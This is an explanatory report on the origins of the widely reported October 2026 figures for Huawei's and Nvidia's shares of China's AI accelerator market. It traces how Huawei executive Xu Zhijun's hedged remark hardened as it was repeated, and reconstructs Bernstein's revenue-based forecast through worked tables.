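# Where the October 2026 figures for Huawei's and Nvidia's shares of China's AI chip market come from

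## The four figures and the ways to count a market share

In early October 2026, news sites reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, held about 50% of China's market for AI accelerators, up from 3% in 2022. They also reported that the share held by Nvidia, the American chip designer, had fallen from 95% to 8% over the same four years. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run AI models in a data centre. The four figures come from several sources.

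凤凰网's *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026), a short item published on 3 October by the Chinese portal also known as iFeng, gives all four figures. Its writer credited the 50% and the 8% to unnamed institutions and to data from Huawei Connect, a Huawei conference, and gave no source for the 2022 figures. The 50% and the 8% match a forecast by Bernstein, an equity research and brokerage firm. The 95% matches the share that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, says his company held before the US export controls. ABC News had reported both the forecast and Huang's figure in June, in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said only that Huawei's chips were ahead on the company's own data, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The market research firm IDC, which counts units, put Nvidia ahead by 34% to 28% in the first half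 of 2026, as TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported.

### The chips and their sellers

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package, in which one or more dies do the arithmetic and stacks of memory beside them supply the data. The research group Epoch AI notes both uses in its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei's 910C has two arithmetic dies in one package, so a tally of dies would count each 910C twice. Market researchers mostly count packages, or the cards (circuit boards) that carry them.

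Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs its accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Four are relevant here: the A100, which dates from 2020, and the H100, H200 and H20, which belong to the next generation, Hopper. The H100 began shipping in 2022, and the H20 is a weaker model for Chinese buyers. Newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, have followed. Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, has only a small part of the Chinese market.

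Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. The 910C was its most capable chip in 2025. The Ascend 950 followed in 2026, in two versions with the same compute silicon but different memory. The 950PR, in mass production since early in the year, has slower memory and suits the stage in which an AI model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has faster memory. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

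Four other Chinese suppliers recur in the estimates: Cambricon, Hygon, T-Head and Kunlunxin. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, lists the first three beside Huawei as the domestic suppliers with a growing role. Cambricon and Hygon are chip companies, while T-Head is the chip unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, and Kunlunxin is the chip business of the search company Baidu. Alibaba and Baidu run large data centres, so they can be customers for their own subsidiaries' chips.

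### Export controls from 2022 to late 2026

The comparison in the news starts in 2022, the year the controls began. That October, the United States banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, which the rule allowed. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department changed the limits to cover those versions too. Nvidia then made the H20, a Hopper chip cut down further to fit the new limits. Tom's Hardware attributes Nvidia's dominance in China largely to H20 sales.

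That business stopped in 2025, when Washington moved to block the H20 as well. The Trump administration gradually relented, but the block had already alarmed Beijing. According to ServerNews, Chinese officials began pressing companies to switch to domestic accelerators while Nvidia waited for permission to sell again. Chinese firms now also need approval in China to import Nvidia chips that comply with US rules, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

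In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The US formally changed its policy in January 2026 and began reviewing H200 export applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, would pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US would charge a 25% tariff on them. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. These terms come from a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

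Nvidia's deliveries to China stayed small even after it got permission to sell there. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia had its licences and was restarting production. By May, shipments were stuck at customs because Chinese and US demands conflicted, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarised. Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, while US regulators required that chips ordered by Chinese clients stay in China. Small batches worth less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue got through in its second quarter.

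In the third quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia by contrast sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales guidance. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Earlier that month Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, although several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. So in late 2026 the H200 could legally be exported under licence and Chinese buyers wanted it, but it was effectively not on sale in China.

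### What a share measures

A company's market share is its sales divided by all sellers' sales in the same market, over the same period and in the same measure. Defining one of these terms differently can change the share by tens of percentage points, even when the companies' actual sales are the same.

Measuring a market by money, units or computing power gives different shares whenever the sellers' chips differ in price or performance. Suppose a market has two sellers. In one year, Firm A ships 600,000 chips at $10,000 each, and Firm B ships 400,000 at $25,000 each. Each of B's chips has four times the computing power of one of A's.

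| | Firm A | Firm B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Revenue | $6 billion | $10 billion | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Computing power, in units of one A chip | 600,000 | 1,600,000 | 27% | 73% |

Firm A leads comfortably by units but trails Firm B by revenue and by computing power, so both firms could truthfully say they lead the market. B's lead is larger by computing power than by revenue because its chips have four times the computing power of A's but cost only two and a half times as much.

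Real chips differ by more than this, so Huawei's share can be much smaller by computing power than by units. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million of its own. If those two were the whole market, Huawei would have about 20% of the units. Epoch also converts each chip into H100-equivalents, meaning its rated arithmetic as a multiple of one H100's. The totals are then 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which would give Huawei less than 4%. These are worldwide figures, and most of Nvidia's total consists of new chips far above the limit that the US set for China in 2022, so they are weak evidence of who leads inside China.

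Computing power can also be measured in different ways. Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, is rated at 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950 in a low-precision number format, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as a 950DT. For some kinds of work, memory speed limits performance more than arithmetic speed does. That may be part of why industry analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 series is "by some measures" roughly comparable to the H200, while Epoch puts the 950DT's arithmetic speed at about half that of the older H100. Epoch also warns that these ratings don't account for software, where it considers Huawei well behind.

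The period a market share covers also matters, especially for Nvidia in 2026. Its licensed Hopper sales to China were tiny in the second quarter and $2.4 billion in the third, and its plans include none after that. A share for the first half of the year leaves out the third-quarter sales, while a share for the third quarter alone would overstate Nvidia's position if read as a full-year figure.

Market share can also be measured by the installed base, which is all the chips in use, regardless of when they were bought. The installed base changes slowly, so a company that dominated a market for years can lose most of the new sales and still have made most of the chips in use. Suppose that before the year in the table, Firm B had already sold a million chips and Firm A 100,000, all still running. By the end of that year, A has shipped 60% of the year's chips but made only a third of those in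 use.

The shares also depend on how an analyst defines China's market. It can mean chips delivered to the mainland, or chips bought by Chinese companies anywhere, including for data centres abroad, where Beijing was content to let them use Nvidia. An analyst may count or leave out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, depending on whether they record a chip when it leaves the factory, when the buyer pays or when it clears mainland customs. Smuggled chips, which have figured in several recent court cases, may not be counted at all.

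Market shares also depend on which product is counted. Some analysts report shares of the market for AI servers, which are complete computers containing accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and networking. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026), for instance, describes an outlook for the server market despite its title. Servers hold different numbers of accelerators, so shares of servers sold can differ from shares of chips sold. The choice of product matters more when shares are measured in money. Huawei links its chips into very large systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks. An analyst who counts the price of the whole system for Huawei but only the price of the cards for a rival will get a higher share for Huawei than one who counts only the price of the chips for both.

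Market shares also depend on how analysts count the chips that Alibaba and Baidu make for their own use. A merchant chip is one that its maker sells to outside customers. When Alibaba installs a T-Head chip in its own cloud, it makes no outside sale and the chip may have no market price, so an analyst who measures revenue must either assign it a price or leave it out. Leaving such chips out raises every other company's share. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's count for 2025, in which Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin together account for 381,000 cards in a market of about four million. Removing all of them would raise Nvidia's share from 55% to about 61%, but this is the extreme case, since some surely went to outside buyers.

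Two other percentages are easy to confuse with the ones in the October news. Li's headline figure of more than 50% is the domestic share, meaning the combined share of all Chinese suppliers in China's market, while Huawei's reported 50% is for one company. If both figures use the same way of counting, they can both be right only if the other Chinese suppliers sell very little or the domestic share is well above 50%. Tom's Hardware also writes that China once brought in up to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That is a percentage of Nvidia's worldwide sales, so it measures Nvidia's dependence on China rather than its share of China's market.

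The last distinction is between an estimate and a forecast. An estimate covers a period that has ended, so others can check it against shipment records and company accounts, while a forecast covers a period that hasn't. Anyone forecasting Nvidia's 2026 share at the end of 2025 had to guess how many H200s Washington would license and how many Beijing would let in, and the second number was still unsettled in November. With three months of 2026 left, the iFeng item stated that Huawei's share "has reached" 50%.

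## How the figures reached the news

The reports go back to an answer that Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu in English) gave to journalists in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. He gave no percentages, but a short Chinese news item of 3 October includes them beside his name. By then, reports of his answer had already dropped its main qualification.

### What Xu said

Huawei used its 2026 Connect conference to launch Peerium, a way of linking up to a million processors so that they work as one computer. The press release Huawei (2026) issued that day is about this technology and contains no market shares. After the launch, Xu and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, took questions. Most were technical, but one journalist asked whether and where Huawei would sell its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD (a large system built from Ascend 950 chips) abroad, what the company's market share in China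 was, and what Xu thought of the country's push to make its own chips.

Xu addressed market share in one sentence of his reply, according to the transcript that China Economic Net, a state-run news site, published on 7 October. He said that Nvidia's share in China is very hard to work out, but that going by the data Huawei can count, Ascend "should already have passed" Nvidia. The Chinese word for "should", 应该, marks an inference here, as in "the parcel should have arrived by now". Xu gave no percentage for either company, didn't specify a period, and didn't say whether he meant chips, money or computing power. Market share doesn't come up elsewhere in the session.

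The only sales volume he gave was for an older product, a system that links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips. He said Huawei had delivered more than a thousand of these systems, which makes at least 384,000 chips. He didn't date the deliveries, and the total leaves out any Ascend chips that Huawei sold in other forms, so it can't be used to calculate Huawei's share of one year's market. Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards, but neither man said how many of those cards it had delivered.

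Huawei's own English text is firmer. In the session summary that Huawei (2026) sent out through a press-release service on 30 September, the journalist asks Xu outright for market share data, and Xu answers that "based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA". This version omits "should" and has "the data we have collected" in place of "the data we are able to count", which is a weaker hint that Huawei can't see part of the market. It keeps the preceding remark about how hard Nvidia's share is to establish.

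The hedged text is probably closer to what Xu said in the room, but we can't be certain because both texts are edited summaries. Three Chinese outlets printed the answer in identical words, so they probably had a common text from Huawei. A company editor would have had little reason to add doubt to a flattering claim, while a translator could easily have left out a doubt Xu had expressed. If so, the claim first became firmer inside Huawei, before anyone wrote a headline about it.

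### From "should have" to "has", and from "share" to "sales"

On the day of the session, Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) mainly covered Xu's views on AI safety. It also reported him saying that Huawei could not produce enough AI computing equipment for its home market. The claim about Nvidia spread two weeks later, after the English summary came out.

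By then Xu's claim about market share had also been changed into one about sales. On 2 October the Russian site ServerNews reported that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China by sales, citing a 30 September story in The Register, a British technology site. The link to that story contains the words "AI chip sales top Nvidia", so the change probably came from The Register. Further down, ServerNews correctly reported that Xu was talking about market share and using Huawei's own data. A week later the Hungarian site HardverFokusz gave only the sales version and said Xu had "announced" it at the conference, when he had in fact been answering a question.

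The difference between "share" and "sales" matters here because a share can be of anything, including all the chips now running in Chinese data centres. "Sales" rules out that reading, and many readers will take it to mean money. Xu had not specified either sales or money.

Huawei's unhedged English text of the session was probably translated back into Chinese. On 2 October the semiconductor news outlet Xinzhixun (芯智讯) posted a long Chinese version on the iFeng portal, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) ("Xu Zhijun: Huawei Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's"). It follows the English almost sentence by sentence and leaves the English word "infrastructure" untranslated in one of Liao's answers. In this version, Xu says in Chinese that Ascend "has" surpassed Nvidia. Ten days later a columnist's article on DoNews, *95%到8%* (2026) ("From 95% to 8%"), put nearly the same sentence in quotation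 marks as Xu's own words, although it had probably been translated into English and back.

The hedged Chinese transcript appeared on 6 October, and two of the outlets that printed it left the hedge out of their headlines. 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), published by the business news site Jiemian, uses "has passed" in the title but "should already have passed" in the text. 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), published that evening by the technology and business site Huxiu, also omits the hedge from its title. Its bullet-point summary keeps the condition that the claim rests on countable data, but the bold sentence above the summary states Huawei's lead as fact.

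Some outlets were more careful. On 8 October the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES wrote that Xu "believes" Ascend has passed Nvidia. Two days later Jinjiao Caijing, a Chinese finance writer's account that Huxiu reposts, kept the "should" and pointed out that this was Huawei's judgement from its own data, and that Huawei had disclosed neither a specific share nor a counting method. But the summary above the article on Huxiu states the claim as fact.

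### The item with all four figures

The article that combined Xu's claim with the 50%, 8%, 95% and 3% figures appeared on iFeng on the afternoon of 3 October. Kuai Keji (快科技), a Chinese technology news site, wrote it and posted it through iFeng's open publishing platform, where outside accounts upload their own articles and iFeng only stores them.

Kuai Keji began with Xu's answer and shortened it further, reporting him as saying that Ascend's share in China had overtaken Nvidia's and leaving out the word "should" and the source of the data. The next two sentences give the four figures, the only part of the item with no counterpart in the transcripts. The rest comes from the question session, where Xu talked about the limits of China's chip factories and Liao about the fading importance of CUDA (Nvidia's programming software) and the six or seven Chinese laboratories that he expects to need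 clusters of about 256,000 cards.

Kuai Keji attributed the 50% and the 8% to unnamed institutions and to data "newly released" at Huawei Connect. The conference is a doubtful source, because the launch-day press release contains no market shares and Xu gave none when a journalist asked for them. He also said Nvidia's share is very hard to work out, which would have been strange if Huawei had put it at 8% the same day. A conference speech may have included a slide with the numbers, but Kuai Keji cited no speech or slide.

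A simpler explanation is that the writer combined two sources. The ranking, with Ascend ahead, would have come from the conference, and the numbers from a market researcher. Of those numbers, the 50% and the 8% match Bernstein's forecast for 2026. Crediting both sources together makes the numbers look like results that Huawei had confirmed. This would also explain the wording "has reached", because Xu had spoken of something that had already happened and the writer would have put the forecast in the same tense.

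Kuai Keji probably took the rest from Huawei's English summary or Xinzhixun's translation, because its item came out three days before the hedged Chinese transcript. The item also shares a small mistake with the translation, giving the conference's Chinese name as 全连接 where Huawei writes 全联接. Neither text has the "should", so a writer working from either one could not have left it out.

A search of Chinese-language news found no report from before 3 October with all four figures. There may be an earlier one in another language, and Kuai Keji may have copied the figures from another source.

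### Later versions

On 8 October Kuai Keji repeated the figures with the same vague credit, this time putting "50% to 8%" in the headline. Xu's claim had changed again, and the article now said Huawei's managers had told the media that the company's accelerators were more popular in China than Nvidia's. Popularity is not the same as market share, particularly where two governments restrict what customers may buy from one of the sellers.

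Some details in the same item are hard to reconcile with its headline. Huawei was supplying the 950PR only in small batches. It was still testing the systems built on the 950DT, and volume deliveries of those would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Production was the biggest bottleneck. A 50% share is still possible, but Huawei would have had to reach it mostly with older chips. If the 50% refers to all of 2026, part of it depended on deliveries in the fourth quarter, which had only just begun.

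DoNews followed on 12 October with the column already mentioned, whose headline uses only the two Nvidia figures. The columnist wrote that a few years ago, 95 of every 100 AI accelerator cards in China carried Nvidia's logo. That is a unit share, and the columnist cited no source for it. A few lines later, the columnist gives the same percentage as Nvidia's share of the world market. A reader who sees the comparison in this form will naturally take the 8% to mean eight of every 100 cards, although Bernstein was forecasting sales by value.

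The last version is from 30 November. *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026) ("Huawei's share in China overtakes Nvidia's"), published by the site Kuai Keji (快科技), presented Xu's answer of ten weeks earlier as something he had said "recently", and gave no percentages. Xu had spoken of the data Huawei is able to count, but the article said he relied on the "full-scope" statistics that Huawei holds internally, so data he had acknowledged were partial were presented as complete. By this time IDC's count for the first half of the year, with Nvidia still ahead in units, had been public for more than six weeks.

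Kuai Keji altered Xu's remarks on supply in the same way. In Huawei's English summary, Xu says the supply of Chinese chips is at least "assured", meaning that no foreign government can cut it off. In its November item, Kuai Keji changed this to "ample", even though the headline was about Huawei not having enough chips to meet demand.

### Xu's answer as evidence

Xu is well placed to know Huawei's side of the comparison, because the company has exact records of how many chips of each model it has delivered and to whom. It has no such records for Nvidia, some of whose chips reach Chinese companies through smugglers or run in data centres abroad. But Huawei must hear something about what else the companies training AI models in China use, because it talks to them, and Xu said it was discussing the 950DT with them at length.

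This gap in Huawei's knowledge probably skews its data in its own favour. Huawei can count all of its own chips but only some of Nvidia's, so its data will overstate Ascend's position unless it adds an estimate for the chips it can't see. Xu didn't say whether Huawei does so. His "should" may reflect this problem, which is one reason it matters that the word was later dropped.

A ranking also gives much less information than a pair of market shares. Xu's statement would be true if Huawei had 30% of the market and Nvidia 29%, or if they had 50% and 8%, so it doesn't support either number in the news. It doesn't directly contradict IDC's figures either, because Xu may have meant a different period or measure. The claim is therefore hard to refute, but it is weak evidence for the same reason.

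Huawei had an interest in making this claim, too. It had just launched a system that it wants Chinese developers to train their models on, and developers are more willing to rewrite their software for a chip if they think everyone else is moving to it. Later in the same answer, Xu argued that China must become fully self-sufficient in chips, which is easier to defend if Chinese chips are already ahead.

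However, he was fairly frank about Ascend's weaknesses. He said that Chinese chips are less advanced, that Ascend still lags some competitors, and that not many 950PRs had reached the market. This makes it less likely that the claim was mere boasting. He also said that supply falls far short of demand, but this is weaker evidence of candour, since a seller loses little by saying publicly that customers want more than it can make.

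The shortage does matter for how to read the share, though. Xu said Huawei sells what it can produce, and he expects worldwide supply and demand to balance only around 2029, perhaps later in China. A company can hold half the market and still leave most demand unmet, because market share counts only the chips sold. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 chips, Huawei delivers 30 and all other sellers together deliver another 30. Huawei then has half the market but meets less than a third of the demand.

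Huawei's share would hold only while the other sellers were also short of chips. If they supplied 30 more chips in the same example, Huawei's share would drop to a third even if its own sales stayed the same. Jinjiao Caijing wrote that not all the demand Nvidia has left unmet goes to Huawei, and cited a Reuters report on shipments to ByteDance by Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chip company. So Huawei's share in 2026 depends on how many chips it can make and how many its rivals can deliver. Xu gave no figures for either. He did say that Huawei exports only very small quantities, so nearly all the Ascend chips it sells go to customers in China.

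## The Bernstein forecast behind 50% and 8%

The 50% and 8% figures were published ten months before the October reports. On 5 December 2025, TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) summarised a new Bernstein report. Bernstein's analysts predicted that in 2026 Huawei would hold roughly half of China's AI chip market and Nvidia 8%. They expected AMD, another American company, to replace Nvidia as the second-largest seller in China, with about 12%.

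The forecast then spread mostly at second and third hand. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reported the 8% share for Nvidia and a combined share of around 80% for Chinese suppliers, crediting Chinese media that had cited Bernstein. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* took the same numbers from Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, and also named Chinese media as the intermediary.

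No known document attributes the October figures to Bernstein. Kuai Keji credited unnamed institutions, so the link is an inference. It is fairly safe because both percentages and the year match, and Chinese media had been repeating the forecast for months. Another firm could have reached the same two percentages independently, but that is unlikely. The two older figures, 95% and 3%, probably have a different origin, because they are for 2022 and public accounts of Bernstein's estimates go back only to 2023.

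### A share of sales in dollars

TMTPost did not say whether the percentages were shares of chips sold or of revenue. They are fairly clearly shares of revenue, because a chart The Economist later published, citing Bernstein, shows the revenue Bernstein expected each company to earn in China in 2026. Diakov, who described Bernstein's modelling for the website AIGazine, likewise gave Huawei about $12 billion and half the market.

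| Seller | Sales in 2026, $ billion | Share of the $23.1 billion listed | Share of a $24.2 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 12.1 | 52% | 50% |
| AMD | 3.0 | 13% | 12% |
| Cambricon | 2.1 | 9% | 9% |
| Hygon | 2.0 | 9% | 8% |
| Nvidia | 2.0 | 9% | 8% |
| Alibaba | 1.2 | 5% | 5% |
| Baidu | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |
| Sellers not listed | 1.1 (implied) | – | 5% |

The seven companies' sales add up to $23.1 billion, but if Huawei's $12.1 billion is exactly 50% of the market, the market totals $24.2 billion. The larger total fits the published forecast better because it gives AMD 12% and Nvidia 8%, the shares TMTPost reported, while the smaller total gives them 13% and 9%. The missing $1.1 billion would be the sales of companies too small for the chart. Tom's Hardware names several candidates, including Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame, all Chinese designers of graphics processors.

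The close match makes it very unlikely that Bernstein was counting chips, since these companies sell very different products at different prices. Bernstein also had a practical reason to measure revenue, because its clients are investors and it uses its forecasts to rate stocks and set target prices. A company's revenue matters more for that work than the number of cards it ships.

It is less clear whether Bernstein counted the chips that Alibaba and Baidu make for their own use. The two companies together have 8% of the forecast market, so counting those chips or leaving them out would change Huawei's share by a few points at most, unless the companies' own use is much larger than it appears from the chart.

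The five Chinese companies in the table have $18.1 billion of the $23.1 billion, or 78%. If the sellers missing from the chart are also all Chinese, the domestic share is $19.2 billion out of $24.2 billion, or 79%. Both results agree with the share of around 80% that KrASIA and Tom's Hardware reported. The remaining fifth belongs to AMD and Nvidia. The October reports mention only Huawei and Nvidia, so a reader could think that all foreign companies together were down to 8%.

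### Sales of $24 billion and demand of at least $37 billion

Bernstein's forecast for 2026 is part of a longer series, but at first sight it doesn't fit the other years. According to Diakov, Bernstein valued China's AI chip market at $37 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $69 billion in 2027 and $88 billion in 2028. A market of $24.2 billion in 2026 would be a strange dip in that growth.

The larger numbers probably measure demand, meaning what Chinese customers would buy if they could, while the 2026 chart measures what sellers could deliver. gotodistance relayed the same series in more detail in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a post on a forum about the Chinese military, and described the $37 billion and $88 billion figures as demand. A forum post is a weak source, but its figures agree with Diakov's wherever the two overlap. The post also gives Bernstein's estimates of what Chinese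 companies would supply, including $19 billion in 2026, almost exactly the Chinese total in the table above.

| Year | Demand, $ billion | Chinese supply, $ billion | Chinese supply as a percentage of demand | Chinese share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 16 | 43% | 58% |
| 2026 | not reported | 19 | – | about 79% |
| 2027 | 69 | 39 | 57% | not reported |
| 2028 | 88 | 91 | 103% | 93% |

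The last two columns have different denominators. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied $16 billion of AI chips, which is 43% of demand, but Bernstein gave them a share of 58%. If $16 billion is 58% of the total, the total is about $27.6 billion. That would be the value of all the AI chips Chinese customers managed to buy, about $9 billion less than they wanted.

Bernstein expected the shortage to end by 2028, when Chinese companies would be able to supply $91 billion of chips, slightly more than China's total demand of $88 billion. Some buyers would still choose foreign chips, so Chinese companies would sell $82 billion at home, or 93% of the total, leaving about $9 billion of capacity for export or inventory. Zuhair, in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, took this surplus as a sign that China would try to sell its AI hardware abroad.

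On this reading, the $24.2 billion for 2026 is the supply from all sellers in a year of severe shortage. Bernstein's figure for demand that year isn't in the public accounts of its forecast, but it presumably lies between the $37 billion of 2025 and the $69 billion of 2027. Even if demand had stayed at its 2025 level, sellers would have met only about two-thirds of it, and Huawei's $12.1 billion would have covered a third. This fits Xu Zhijun's remark that Huawei sells what it can produce.

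One secondary account of the forecast puts the domestic share in 2026 at 56%, which can't be right if Huawei has 50%, because that would leave 6% for all the other Chinese companies and Cambricon alone has 9%. The figure doesn't work as Chinese supply divided by demand in 2026 either. Supply is $19 billion, so demand would have to be only $34 billion, which is less than buyers wanted the year before. But it would fit 2027, when Chinese supply is $39 billion and demand is $69 billion. These rounded amounts give 57%, and the unrounded ones could well give 56%. Someone may have mistaken the 2027 ratio of supply to demand for the 2026 domestic share, but this is a guess.

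The 2023 figures cannot be reconciled this way. Diakov wrote that Chinese companies had 19% of the market in 2023 and revenue of $9 billion. If both were true, the whole market would have been worth $47 billion, well above even the demand Bernstein estimated for 2025. The $9 billion may belong to a later year. The 19% is more plausible, since it is close to the 17% Bernstein gave for 2023 in an earlier report.

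### How Bernstein estimated 2025

That earlier report, *China AI* (Lin, Rasgon and Zhu, July 2025), is the best public guide to Bernstein's method. It estimated what Chinese customers wanted to buy that year, then added up what each group of sellers could deliver. Washington had just signalled that Nvidia could sell the H20 in China again, so much of the work was estimating how many sales Nvidia would recover.

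Before the H20 ban, Bernstein had expected demand of $39.5 billion in 2025, with Chinese companies supplying 37% of it, or about $14.6 billion. The analysts estimated the ban would cost Nvidia $16.8 billion in H20 sales. With the ban lifted, they assumed Nvidia could win back only $10.5 billion of that, because it would need time to restart production and would have only about four months left for sales. They added $2.8 billion for the B30, a new Nvidia chip for China that they expected to begin shipping in September, and about $1 billion for AMD. They also assumed Chinese companies would keep $1.5 billion of the extra sales the ban had brought them. Their total supply came to $37 billion, $2.5 billion short of demand.

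Some of these inputs came from channel checks, in which analysts ask customers, suppliers and distributors about orders. Bernstein learned from them that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had accounted for more than 80% of Chinese demand for the H20 in 2024. It also heard that large internet companies might order nearly a million B30s, because the chip was weaker than the H20 but cost about half as much and so offered a similar return. Demand from a few big buyers can change quickly, particularly when their government has preferences about what they buy.

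For the Chinese suppliers, the analysts looked mainly at manufacturing. They thought the main limits in 2025 were factory capacity for making the silicon and capacity for CoWoS, an advanced technique for joining processor dies and memory in one package. They expected domestic production of the relevant 7-nanometre chips to grow quickly, raising the Chinese suppliers' share of the market from 17% in 2023 to about 55% in 2027.

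By December Bernstein expected Chinese companies' share to reach about 80% in 2026, a much higher share than it had forecast in July, and a year sooner. It expected this even though it had not become more optimistic about the shortage. In July Lin and colleagues had thought that supply might catch up with demand by 2027, but the later forecast showed shortages in 2026 and 2027 and balance only from 2028. The forecast domestic share rose mainly because Bernstein now expected Nvidia to sell much less in China.

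### Two figures for Nvidia in 2025

Public accounts of Bernstein's work also disagree about the level from which Nvidia's share fell. TMTPost reported that the share was about 66% in 2024 and 54% in 2025. But a June 2026 Associated Press article, carried by ABC News, gives Bernstein's estimate for 2025 as about 40%, with Huawei at roughly the same level. The lower figure was probably in use by mid-January, when DIGITIMES published Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, which also cited Bernstein.

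The 40% and 54% figures for Nvidia's 2025 share can't both come from the same version of the estimates. In the longer series, Chinese companies had 58% of sales that year, which leaves at most 42% for Nvidia. The 40% figure fits that series, with about 2% left for AMD, but 54% is too high.

The 54% does fit the July report, which put total supply at $37 billion. Subtracting $16.1 billion for Chinese companies (the original $14.6 billion plus the extra $1.5 billion) and $1 billion for AMD leaves $19.9 billion for Nvidia, or 54%. This doesn't prove that Bernstein calculated the figure this way. The adjustments in the July text total $38.5 billion if the extra Chinese sales are counted separately, so Bernstein must have treated some of them as overlapping, and other ways of handling the overlap put Nvidia a few points higher. But this is a simple explanation for the 54%, and it suggests that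 the figure assumed a recovery in H20 sales.

If so, Bernstein revised its estimate of Nvidia's sales and did not change what it was measuring. Nvidia's sales fell from about $20 billion in the first version to $11 billion in the second, so Bernstein had removed roughly two-thirds of the $13.3 billion it had expected from the return of the H20 and the launch of the B30. That would be a natural correction after Chinese officials began pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Chinese companies' sales are about $16 billion in both versions, but their share of 2025 sales rose from 43% to 58% because the total fell from $37 billion to about $27.6 billion.

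TMTPost's summary would then have combined a new forecast for 2026 with an old estimate for 2025. The mistake could also have been in its source. Either way, comparing 54% with 8% exaggerates the forecast one-year fall in Nvidia's share, although a drop from 40% to 8% is still very large. The Tom's Hardware article avoided the problem by comparing 66% in 2024 with 8% in 2026.

The Decoder reported IDC's figure of 55% for Nvidia's share in 2025. That figure doesn't support Bernstein's 54%, because IDC counted cards, a different measure from Bernstein's, so the two could agree only by chance.

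The choice of baseline also affects how much of Huawei's rise in share appears to come from its own sales growth. If Huawei had about 40% of a $27.6 billion market in 2025, its sales were around $11 billion, and the $12.1 billion forecast for 2026 would be only about 10% higher. Its share would rise by ten points mostly because the rest of the market was shrinking. Even if Huawei's sales did not grow and everyone else's matched the forecast, its share in 2026 would be about 48%.

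Huawei's own figures differ from Bernstein's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that the company expected about $12 billion in 2026, which agrees with Bernstein, but put its 2025 revenue at only $7.5 billion. That would be 27% of Bernstein's total for 2025, far from level with Nvidia. Bernstein may have counted complete systems where Huawei counted chips, or its 2025 estimate for Huawei may have been too high. If Huawei's figures are right, the growth in its sales would matter much more.

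### The assumptions about 2026

Huawei's 50% share in the Bernstein forecast depends on low sales for Nvidia. Bernstein expected Nvidia to sell $2.0 billion in 2026, less than a fifth of the $11 billion implied for 2025. The forecast was in print by 5 December 2025, before the United States formally opened the way for H200 exports in January 2026. It could hold only if Washington kept refusing licences, Beijing turned the chips away, or both. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these Bernstein expected.

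The shares are sensitive to this assumption because the total market is small. If Nvidia sold more than Bernstein expected and the other sellers sold as much as it forecast, Nvidia's share would be higher and Huawei's lower. It is reasonable to assume the other sellers' sales would hold up in a year when buyers want more chips than they can get.

| Nvidia's sales in China in 2026, $ billion | Total market, $ billion | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
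|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (Bernstein's forecast) | 24.2 | 8% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 25.2 | 12% | 48% |
| 7.0 | 29.2 | 24% | 41% |
| 12.1 | 34.3 | 35% | 35% |

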